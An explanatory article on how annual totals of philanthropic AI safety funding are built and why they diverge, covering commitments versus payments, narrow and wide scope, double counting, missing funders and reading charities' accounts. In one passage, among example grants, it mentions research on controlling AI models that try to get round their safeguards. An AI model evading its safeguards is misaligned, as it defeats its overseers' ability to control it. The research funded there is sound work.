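# How philanthropic funding for AI safety is totalled, and where the totals go wrong

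## What is being added up, and who gives it?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially the catastrophic harm that very capable future systems might cause. It includes technical research, such as research on how to make a system pursue the aims its developers intended, and many people also use the term for policy work and the training of new researchers. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Independent nonprofits depend heavily on gifts, and a large share of those gifts comes from a handful of very rich people through foundations, advisers and funds.

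A funding total is an estimate of how much philanthropists give to AI safety in a year. No official body compiles one, so funders and independent researchers make their own. They add up either the grants of known funders (a top-down tally) or the budgets of the organisations that do the work (a bottom-up sum). The largest published totals for 2024 are several times the smallest. Some of the gap comes from errors and missing data, but even careful estimates can differ because they count the money at different stages between donor and final recipient, or because they define the field differently.

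### The path of a dollar

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Their fortune comes from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, looks for things to fund. Coefficient Giving writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

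Those staff investigate an organisation and recommend a grant, but the money can come from several places. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (a kind of US nonprofit with more freedom to lobby), and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends gifts. A grant recommended by the same team can therefore appear in public records under any of these names.

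The dollar might then go to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, records a $25.6 million three-year grant from Coefficient to BlueDot in 2025. BlueDot pays for its own staff and courses, but in 2026 it also began making grants on a large scale. By 1 November it had given away $9.15 million in 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity. This makes it partly a regranting fund, a body that receives money from other funders and grants it to others. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular grant came from Coefficient's money or someone else's. The final recipient spends the dollar on something like a salary or computing time.

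Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises panels of evaluators and publishes the grants they recommend. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a "receiving charity" for each recommendation, and this is often a different body from the group that does the work. For example, Ashgro, Inc. is the receiving charity for a $200,000 recommendation to AI Safety Camp, and for several other small projects in the round.

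Money also moves from fund to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that made small grants, closed in August 2026. Its managers said in *Closing the LTFF* that they would distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders allocate money together. The rest would seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. A gift that reached the LTFF early in 2026 could therefore be counted in two funds' totals before any researcher received it.

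### Committed, paid, spent

Anyone totalling this funding has to choose whether to count commitments, disbursements or expenditure. A commitment is a sum that a funder has approved or promised, often for several years, whether or not it has paid any of it. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out in a given period. Expenditure is what the receiving organisation spends on its work in that period.

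Suppose a foundation approves a $12 million grant to a research group, to cover three years, and pays it in three equal instalments. The group needs most of the first year to hire people, so it starts slowly. (The grant is invented.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $12M | $0 | $0 | $12M |
| Paid | $4M | $4M | $4M | $12M |
| Spent | $2.5M | $4.5M | $5M | $12M |

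AI safety's first-year funding from this grant can correctly be given as twelve million, four million or two and a half million, depending on whether commitments, payments or spending are counted. The largest figure is nearly five times the smallest. In the second year the order reverses, and the commitment figure is zero even though the group is busier than before. The three rows agree only over the whole life of the grant. In a field where new grants keep getting bigger, commitments will tend to exceed payments, and payments will tend to exceed spending, so a total built from commitments will usually be the largest.

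Real announcements are seldom this clear, and the verb is often the only clue to whether money has been promised or paid. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses "committed". FAR.AI, a research organisation that receives funding, announced that it had "secured" more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) makes clear that these were funding commitments, so the figure concerns FAR.AI's future budgets as much as its 2025 budget.

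The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave an unusually full breakdown of its 2025 round, in which it recommended $34.33 million. When SFF published the results, $6.15 million had already gone out as early grants and about $18.5 million was waiting to be distributed. The other $9.7 million was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. SFF also warns that some recommendations may never become grants because they prove too difficult to arrange. A list of totals doesn't show which commitments are firm and which are fairly soft.

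The gap between money committed and money paid out can be large even when every commitment is firm. Manifund cites a September 2026 report by the news site Inside Philanthropy on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Across all its programmes, most of them outside AI safety, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

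Advisers report the money they have "directed". Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on grants, and the donors can either pay the recommended organisations themselves or pay into one of Longview's funds. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organisation "directed over $50 million in 2025" across its funds and its advisory services. "Directed" covers both advised money (a donor's own gift, made on Longview's recommendation) and money that Longview granted from its funds. The word indicates whose judgement was involved, but not whose money it was or whether anyone had paid it yet.

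### Narrow and wide scope

The other choice is what counts as AI safety. Under the narrow scope, a total covers only research on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The wide scope, often called "AI safety and security", adds policy work, training programmes, community-building and the security of AI systems.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) shows how much the wide scope includes. Its examples of past grants include research at Redwood Research on keeping control of AI models that try to get round their safeguards, which belongs in any total. They also include a benchmark for AI hacking skills, public data on computing trends, think-tank studies of export-relevant chip security, scholarships, and online courses with more than 4,500 participants. Reasonable people would disagree about which of these other items to exclude.

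For Coefficient, the effect of the choice is visible in its own figures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The September 2026 post on scaling gives $168 million and $351 million for the same years, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. The wide figure is more than three and a half times the narrow one in 2024 and a little over twice it in 2025, so the growth rate changes with the scope as well: the narrow figure more than tripled, the wide one roughly doubled. (The letter speaks of "giving" and the post of sums "committed", so the two may not measure quite the same point either. And the post's wording does not mention policy grants, which most wide definitions would include.)

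A total can also include money for other causes when someone counts all of a funder's grants as AI safety funding. Most of SFF's grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, but its 2025 recommendations also include $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $30,000 for a group that plans how to feed people after global disasters. Longview also works on nuclear weapons, and its later, higher figure for 2025, over $75 million, covers all its causes.

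### The main funders

Ten names appear repeatedly in attempts to total the field. The amounts below are Manifund's figures for 2025. Several are estimates, and the figures as a whole mix commitments, recommendations and payments.

| Funder | Whose money, and how it moves | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, with Good Ventures | Mostly Tuna's and Moskovitz's; staff seek out grants in about a dozen causes, of which AI safety is one | $409M |
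| Longview Philanthropy | Advises donors who give over $1 million a year, and runs pooled funds such as the Frontier AI Fund | $60M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Evaluators recommend, Tallinn pays; Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026 | $35M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures; funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $30M |
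| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 | about $15M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation; mainly academic research | $10M |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Advocacy nonprofit that also makes grants | $7M |
| Manifund | Public platform where donors back projects, or give budgets to individual "regrantors" who choose for them | $6M |
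| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Pooled donations, small grants to individuals and new projects; closed in August 2026 | $1.2M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Draws on its stake in OpenAI; in June 2026 it was finalising over $130 million in "AI resilience" grants | $0 |

Manifund warns that some of the money in the last column may appear in more than one row, so adding up the column could count it more than once. AISTOF, for instance, makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. Manifund also maintains Trace, a database of more than 4,900 grants, in which it fills the gaps left by funders that do not report with what it labels best guesses.

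Coefficient's row in the table is about two and a half times the size of all the others together, so choosing the wrong figure for it could distort the total more than leaving out Manifund, the LTFF and FLI entirely. The table's $409 million comes from adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI and one for work on global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own wide figure for the same year is $351 million, and its narrow one is $157 million.

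There are also fewer independent donors than rows. Almost half the money in SFF's main 2026 round comes from Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, although SFF looks like a rival to Coefficient. He accounts for $29.0 million of the recommended grants, and Tallinn for $34.1 million. Funding has diversified somewhat, though. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes.

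### What people use the totals for

People most often use these totals to judge how neglected the field is. Coefficient Giving (2025) defines neglectedness as the amount of philanthropic money a cause already attracts, and treats it as one of three tests for choosing causes, along with importance and tractability. The reasoning is that the best opportunities in a crowded field already have funders, so an extra dollar should go further in a neglected one. It gives the example of lead exposure, on which philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year, less than 1% of what went to tuberculosis or malaria. That low total helped persuade twelve of them to commit over $125 million to a joint fund.

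In its 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving put philanthropic funding for climate risk at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times the amount for AI safety and security in 2024. The appeal doesn't give the AI total, but the ratio implies $450–750 million. The multiple depends heavily on scope. Counting only technical research reduces Coefficient's own 2024 giving, and if the whole field's total fell by the same proportion, the multiple would rise from 20 to more than 70. Coefficient was also asking for donations at the time, and a small AI total helps that case, though the estimate may well be right.

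Donors use totals, and especially the breakdown by funder, to decide where to give. Some groups want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures also passes over some grants that Coefficient's staff would like to see funded, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. For reasons like these, Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Donors can't check that multiple against any total, but they can see from the breakdown how much of the field's funding comes from the couple behind Good Ventures.

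A funding total may be a poor guide to how much more money the field needs. When EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that the field was short of organisations able to use funding, and that much more money was probably coming. If that is right, a low total could mean either that donors have overlooked good projects or that there are not yet enough projects to fund. The first would call for larger grants to existing groups, and the second for small, speculative early grants to new ones.

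## How is a total built from donors' grants?

A top-down tally starts from the people who give the money. Usually one person with a spreadsheet makes it, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. List the funders that give to AI safety.
2. Export each funder's grants, with recipient, amount and date, from its grant database or payout reports.
3. Decide which of those grants are for AI safety.
4. Remove transfers between the listed funders (netting).
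5. Assign each grant to a year.
6. Add up what is left.
7. Guess at what is missing, such as small donors, private donors and months that funders haven't reported yet.

Every step except the addition takes judgement, so two careful people who start from much the same databases can reach different totals. In *Historical EA funding data* (2025), Jacco Rubens updated someone else's tally of giving within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The new figures for past years didn't match the earlier ones. Rubens had adjusted for inflation, used a different source for one large funder, removed duplicates by a different rule and kept a category called "Other" that the earlier compiler had dropped.

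### The first estimates

Stephen McAleese, who compiled annual totals beginning in 2014, opens *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* with earlier estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10–50 million for 2020, a wide range that probably reflects how little anyone knew.

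In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimated that EA donors gave about $40 million to reducing risks from AI in 2019, roughly a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. Most of the money he counted was listed in a single database, that of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He averaged its grants for 2017 to 2019, because the funder often made grants lasting three years or more and any one year could mislead. That gave about $260 million a year across all causes. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, accounted for another $100 million, none of it relevant to AI.

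Todd guessed that all other donors to AI, biosecurity, other long-term risks and the EA movement itself gave $30 million in total. He roughly tallied the medium-sized donors he knew of, rounded up a bit, and divided the money among the causes by impression. Those causes total about $120 million in his table, so the guess makes up a quarter of it. If he divided the $30 million in proportion to each cause's total, about $10 million of the AI figure comes from this guess. Todd called the estimates "extremely rough" and hadn't checked them with the people involved.

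The $40 million also leaves out anyone who didn't give "under the banner of effective altruism". Todd admitted that this limit was vague, but without it he would have had to include billions of dollars for global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. For AI, the figure is therefore an estimate of one movement's giving, and it excludes any foundation that funded AI safety research for other reasons.

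### McAleese's series

McAleese took the same basic approach, but for AI safety alone and year by year. He exported grant data from Open Philanthropy and several other funds, analysed it with a program he shared, and in January 2025 updated the series to include 2024. He defines AI safety fairly narrowly, as research on risks from advanced AI, especially risks to human survival, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. In practice he applies this definition more loosely, as his examples of AI safety grants from 2023 include $6.9 million for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and $245,000 for a training programme.

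His figures for 2023 were these:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | Median grant, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30M | $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $4.3M | $25,000 |

Together they come to about $80 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave well over half. The SFF figure also includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with a planned first round of $5 million, because Jaan Tallinn was the main donor to both. McAleese was in effect grouping some grants by their main donor.

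These numbers are now out of date. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. That figure uses a wider definition and counts commitments, but it is still more than four times what McAleese found for the three funders in all of 2023.

McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid counting them twice. He did not spread multi-year grants across the years they covered, so his chart spikes in years such as the one when Open Philanthropy approved $11 million for five years of work at one research centre. He also excluded a gift of cryptocurrency worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received in 2021. That is about twice the roughly $336 million that, by his count, Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017. Counting the gift would have made 2021 look like the field's peak, even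 though FLI still held most of the money. Leaving it out is surely better, but then a compiler has to count FLI's own grants as FLI makes them. These are much smaller, and Manifund records eight in 2025, worth $7.08 million.

The FTX Future Fund's grants were also hard to total. The fund drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Its grant database went offline, but McAleese used a surviving copy to estimate $32 million in AI safety grants. He stopped counting at 1 August because the bankruptcy process forced many recipients of later grants to return the money. Even so, he warned that the figure could be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier grants. The database mostly recorded decisions to make grants, and nobody updated it when the money failed to arrive.

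### Which grants are AI safety?

Some compilers rely on the funder's own categories to decide which grants to count. Rubens did this with Open Philanthropy's categories, and Manifund did much the same to reach its $409 million for Coefficient Giving. Of that total, 189 grants worth $324.3 million come from the AI fund, and few people would object to counting those under the wide scope. The other 43 grants, worth $85.0 million, come from the fund for broader catastrophic risks. Whether they count has to be decided grant by grant, which a compiler who counts whole funds doesn't do. The funder can also change its labels or dates. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had reclassified or re-dated some grants.

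A compiler can also count a flat share of a fund's total. The LTFF paid for work on pandemics and on existential risk in general as well as AI. McAleese estimated that about two thirds of its grants were related to AI safety, which reduced its 2023 total from $6.67 million to $4.3 million. This method is quick and fine for a small fund, but the share changes over time. Over the LTFF's whole life up to that point, McAleese put the AI part at about $10 million out of $20 million. Applying that share to 2023 would have given about $3.3 million. The difference of $1 million is small in a total of $80 million, but it would matter a lot to someone studying small grants.

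Sorting the recipients one by one takes longer, but SFF's grants more or less require it. SFF gives the purpose of nearly every recommendation as "general support", so the compiler has to find out what each organisation does. One reviewer did this for the 2025 round by looking briefly at the websites of 89 organisations and assigning each of them one or two causes. The reviewer then calculated a minimum and a maximum for AI. The minimum includes only organisations that the reviewer was highly confident do mainly or only AI work. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that has AI as one of its two causes, as if SFF had meant all of the money for AI. The best guess is the average of the two.

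SFF recommended $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on both AI and biological risks. How much of that counts towards an AI safety total depends on the rule.

| Rule | CLTR money counted as AI safety |
|---|---|
| Minimum: only organisations that do mainly AI work | $0 |
| Maximum: every organisation that does some AI work | $565,000 |
| Average of the two | $282,500 |
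| Flat share of two thirds, as for the LTFF | about $377,000 |

(The reviewer didn't publish a list of the mixed organisations, so CLTR is an inference, but the review's range for biosecurity fits it.)

None of these figures measures what CLTR spent on AI. The same rules apply to its biosecurity work, where the average is again $282,500. For an organisation with two causes, averaging the minimum and maximum splits the money in half, whatever the organisation actually does. An advantage of the method is that the reviewer's averages for AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and everything else sum exactly to the $34.2 million that the 89 organisations received. The maximums would add up to more, because CLTR's $565,000 would be counted under both AI and biosecurity.

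The choice of rule made little difference to the AI total for the round as a whole, because mixed organisations received little of the money. The minimum for AI was $28.2 million, the maximum $30.6 million and the average $29.4 million, or 86% of all the money in the round. But this range covers only the uncertainty about organisations with two causes, and "AI" here is a broad category. It includes the $1.6 million SFF recommended for the AI Policy Institute and the $783,000 it recommended for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, both of which someone counting only technical research would exclude.

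The reviewer considered only what each organisation had done in the past two years, because many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI. That was sensible for a single round, but in a long series, a compiler who labels each organisation once, by its present work, will count earlier grants as AI safety funding even when the organisation was doing something else at the time.

This step is also easy to skip. Manifund aims to count only the AI safety part of each funder's giving, but its 2025 figure for SFF, $35 million, is all of SFF's giving that year. By the reviewer's count, about $5 million of the round went to things other than AI, nearly as much as donors gave through Manifund's own platform that year.

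Newer databases hold too many grants for one person to sort by hand. Manifund's Trace had over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026. Manifund used AI models to assign most of the cause labels and warns that they may be wrong. A wrong label on a typical LTFF grant would not distort a total, but one on a large Open Philanthropy grant could. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million against a median of $257,000, so a few very large grants make up much of its giving. Anyone who adds up machine-labelled grants should at least check the largest ones by hand.

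### Filling the gaps

After adding up the grants, a compiler has to decide whether to include an estimate of the giving that is missing. McAleese kept most of these guesses out of his chart and listed them separately, which is why he called his totals probably conservative. His reasoning about small donors is typical. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. About 10% of that, or some $2.3 million, went to charities concerned with the long-term future. McAleese supposed that a little under half of this was for AI safety, which gave him an estimate of $1 million a year. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two without noticeably changing the total.

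His separate list also has much larger items, including $10 million in grants from OpenAI, another $10 million from a fund set up by an industry body, a government research programme, and a modelled $32 million for safety work inside AI companies. Adding the whole list to the $80 million would give a total for AI safety funding of all kinds, not only philanthropic funding.

Guesses about funders that publish little can be much larger. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gives only running totals. Its account on Manifund's platform shows 17 grants worth $1.75 million in 2025, but the fund also makes grants through other channels. For the first edition of its bulletin, in summer 2026, Manifund seems to have spread the $30 million AISTOF had raised evenly over the fund's three years, giving $10 million a year. By November, Manifund was using an estimate from Trace of $15 million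 for 2025. Trace can name the recipients of only 9% of the money it attributes to AISTOF since the fund began. A compiler who accepted only grants with a named recipient would get a figure about one ninth of Manifund's, which would certainly be too low.

The current year needs a different kind of guess because records come in late. Rubens judged that GiveWell's 2025 records were complete up to the end of June, discarded anything later and doubled the sum. A reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than Rubens's estimate. Doubling works only if the two halves of the year are alike, and big funders don't give at a steady rate. In AI safety, a compiler with records up to July 2026 would have missed August, when Coefficient committed as much as in the whole of 2025.

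### What the method does well

Top-down tallies are popular because they are quick to compile and easy to check. A few funders give most of the visible money, so a compiler can find most of it in an afternoon with three or four databases. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, SFF and Macroscopic account for over nine tenths of the giving that Manifund lists for 2025. The records include dates, names and amounts, so other people can repeat the work and dispute it. Soon after Rubens's post appeared, readers corrected a mislabelled graph and supplied missing data.

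A compiler can sometimes also check a grant against the recipient's records. McAleese's figure of $6.9 million for Epoch AI matches the $6,922,565 listed for the same month in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Such matches make the grants in a tally more credible, but they don't show whether other grants are missing. The nine-tenths figure above has the same weakness, since it is a share of the giving that Manifund already knew about.

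### The funder nobody lists

If a compiler doesn't know about a funder or has no data on its grants, the tally counts that funder's giving as zero. This always makes the total too small, whereas other mistakes can make it too large or too small.

A total built from the grants of the usual AI safety funders misses money from other donors. Epoch's page, for example, shows that in 2025 it received $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah and $100,000 from Girish Sastry, neither of whom is on the usual list of funders. That is a small sum, but nobody knows how many other recipients have donors like these, and few recipients publish a list of their donors.

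Totals can also leave out whole foundations. The first edition of Manifund's bulletin had no row for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors and supports work in Asia and Europe, or for the GTR AI Safety Fund, which belongs to a foundation in Berlin. Both had rows by November 2026, but their cells for 2025 are dashes, so anyone who adds up the column counts both as zero. Astralis has a dash because it publishes no yearly totals. By November 2026 it had reported giving more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, and some of that probably went out in 2025. GTR has been making grants since 2023.

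Lists of funders also go out of date. McAleese left out Longview because it was a smaller funder and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, which was reasonable at the time. But according to Manifund, Longview's count of the money it had moved to reducing AI risk since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million the following June. A total based on a list drawn up in 2023 would now leave out a very large amount of funding.

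The obvious remedy is to count more funders. Rubens first concluded that EA grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, but readers pointed out several gaps in the data. When Rubens added Longview and the donor network Founders Pledge, and used fuller figures for Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, the decline disappeared, and Rubens withdrew the conclusion. Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers had already compared 2023 with 2024 using many more funders, and found that giving had risen. These figures cover all EA causes together, but missing funders can distort a total for AI safety in the same way.

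Rubens could find the extra data only for 2024 and 2025, and noted that those years were now much less comparable with the earlier ones. If a compiler adds newly discovered funders to recent years but not to earlier ones, the chart will show growth even if giving did not increase. A similar problem probably affects any series whose compilers have become better at finding donors. The number of funders in Trace rose from 700 to more than 800 in about three months.

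A compiler can make the opposite error by relying on funders' announcements. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Including only funders that publish their grants avoids this risk. Brian Foerster's *EA Grants Database*, for example, uses a script to collect grant data from major EA funders that publish it. The database is easy to keep up to date, but funders that don't publish their grants count as zero.

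### Could most of the money be elsewhere?

One reader of Rubens's post took the worry much further, arguing that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree and that most of the money going to the relevant charities plausibly, perhaps even probably, comes from grantmakers nobody had counted. If so, the trends in the tally might reflect the habits of a few well-documented funders and be a poor guide to the field.

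The bulletin has no row for two large candidates for an AI safety total, Humanity AI and Current AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems in poorer countries, describes Humanity AI as a coalition of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, more than any funder except Coefficient gave in Manifund's list for 2025. Current AI launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris with $400 million.

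The compilers' main reply is that this money is for something else. Humanity AI and Current AI have so far funded work such as policy research, advocacy, journalism and public education about AI, most of which McAleese's definition excludes. That is a good reason to leave the money out of a narrow total, but a weaker one for the wide totals that have become common, which already include policy work and, in SFF's case, journalism. A compiler who counts the Tarbell Center because SFF funds it, but ignores a similar project because Humanity AI funds it, is sorting by funder. If even a fifth of Humanity AI's pledge met the wide definition, it would add $20 million a year, more than Manifund's figure for AISTOF.

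McAleese had a more factual reply about universities, where outside money seemed most likely to be hiding. He cites a rough argument that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as EA does, since so many academics work on related topics. He disagreed, because he was pretty sure that most of the academic groups he had listed got their money from EA funders in the first place, and so were already in his total. His best guess for other academic funding was about $1 million in a normal year. But his model allowed anything from $220,000 to $64 million, depending mostly on how much of the related research counts, and the top of that range is not far below the $80 million he found for the three main funders in 2023. (Much of the money in question would be government money, which doesn't belong in a philanthropic total anyway.)

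Manifund wrote in its summer 2026 edition that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. That would settle much of the argument if it is right, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. The people who compiled the list were well placed to hear of new donors, but more likely to hear of those in their own circles. Two funders they had missed came to light within a few months, one of which planned to move around $100 million in 2026.

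The reader who raised the objection suggested starting from the charities and adding up what they receive from all donors. A compiler of earlier versions of the series replied that they had wanted to do this, but getting the data for nearly all the relevant charities had turned out to be much harder than they had imagined. The few people they had approached about the project were lukewarm, probably because it looked intractable.

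## How is a total built from organisations' budgets?

For a bottom-up sum, the compiler lists the organisations that do the work, finds out what each one spent in a year, and adds up the spending. This avoids the main weakness of a top-down tally, because the compiler doesn't need to know who the donors are. If a research group spends $3 million from a donor who never disclosed the gift publicly, the money still appears in the group's accounts. But there are far more organisations than large funders, and many publish no accounts. Those that do may also have income from non-philanthropic sources.

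### Farquhar's count for 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar produced an early total by adding up organisations' budgets in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. He counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of superintelligent machines ending human civilisation. He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons.

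| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1.75M | $3.28M | $6.56M | $10.5M |
| Part spent by AI companies | $0 | $0.70M | $1.60M | $2.10M |

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all AI safety work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

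Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work was done rather than the year a funder announced the grant. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had awarded a round of research grants in 2015, mostly to academics. Because money usually takes months to get through a university's offices, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. A $100,000 grant therefore added $37,000 to his 2016 total, whereas a tally by award date would have put all $100,000 in 2015. The percentages came from figures for all the grants together, so they could be wrong for any particular grant.

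For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, he looked at their projects and estimated what share was relevant. A group with two of its five similar-sized projects on AI safety would contribute two fifths of its budget. AI companies published nothing he could use, so he asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on safety. He then assumed a cost of $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He called this a very loose approximation.

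The company figures look somewhat unreliable, and the $1.6 million for 2016 is probably too high. At $300,000 per researcher, it would pay for just over five researchers. Farquhar thought the companies had about that many at the end of the year, but most of those at Google DeepMind had only just arrived, so the average over the year was probably lower.

His figures for non-profits are much more accurate. He regarded MIRI as the only non-profit doing technical research, and put spending in that category at $0.95 million in 2014 and $1.65 million in 2015. MIRI's tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica reproduces in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, list expenses of $947,787 and $1,652,563. His forecast for the category in 2017, $2.08 million, was also close to the $2.12 million that MIRI spent.

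The overall forecast for 2017 was less reliable because it depended on how fast new research centres could hire, and Farquhar hadn't interviewed any of them about it. It also included a placeholder of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had not yet published its figures. One of his breakdowns comes to only $9.09 million, partly because it has no figure for that organisation.

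Farquhar's totals also include spending by companies, which is not philanthropic. Without it, the figures for 2014 to 2016 are $1.75 million, $2.58 million and $4.96 million, so spending grew nearly threefold in two years instead of nearly fourfold. Farquhar himself warned that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model, without necessarily getting ten times as much done.

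### From grants to spending

A simple identity connects what an organisation receives with what it spends:

**expenditure = grants received + other income − rise in reserves**

"Reserves" here means what an organisation owns minus what it owes, which accountants call net assets. If reserves fall, the last term is negative and expenditure is higher than income.

Suppose a research group receives a $10 million grant and saves half of it. It also earns $1 million a year from a government contract, fees and interest. The next year it gets no grants and pays its costs from its savings.

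| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants received | $10M | $0 | $10M |
| Other income | $1M | $1M | $2M |
| Rise in reserves | $5M | −$5M | $0 |
| Expenditure | $6M | $6M | $12M |
| Expenditure less other income | $5M | $5M | $10M |

A top-down tally of payments would give $10 million for the first year and nothing for the second. A bottom-up sum of expenditure, minus other income, gives $5 million for each. Both methods give $10 million over the two years. A compiler who knows the change in reserves can convert expenditure into payments by adding the rise in reserves and subtracting other income.

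The research organisation FAR.AI was in a similar position to the invented group in 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes US charities' tax returns, lists FAR.AI as receiving $23.25 million in contributions, $0.43 million in fees and $0.61 million in investment income. Subtracting the $15.69 million rise in its reserves from that total leaves $8.60 million, which matches the expenses on its return. Some of the rise wasn't cash, since others owed FAR.AI about $2.9 million more at the end of the year than at the start, and accounts can record money as income before it arrives.

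MIRI's recent history is a more extreme case:

| MIRI | Contributions received | Spent | Reserves at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

According to McAleese, the 2021 contributions included $15.6 million from one anonymous cryptocurrency donor. A compiler who looked only at contributions would conclude that support for MIRI had fallen by about 98% in three years, while its spending fell by 4%. Contributions and reserves help a donor judge whether MIRI needs money, and spending helps measure how much research donors are currently paying for.

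In real accounts, income plus the fall in reserves often differs slightly from spending. In 2024 MIRI received $1.53 million from all sources, and its reserves fell by $4.42 million according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025). That accounts for $5.95 million of spending, but MIRI spent $6.51 million. The $0.56 million difference is probably a rise in the value of investments that MIRI still held, which increases reserves without counting as income on the tax return.

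### Taking out money that donors didn't give

The last row of the invented example subtracts other income from expenditure. That assumes the group spends its other income in the year it arrives and pays for everything else from gifts. The assumption is reasonable for government contracts, which usually pay for specified work.

Another way is to multiply expenditure by the share of that year's income that came from gifts. For FAR.AI in 2024 the share was 96%, which gives $8.2 million, against $7.6 million by subtraction. For MIRI, this method gives only $2.5 million, which is far too low. Contributions made up 39% of its small income in 2024, but nearly all the rest of its spending came from reserves built from earlier donations. Subtraction gives a more believable $5.6 million.

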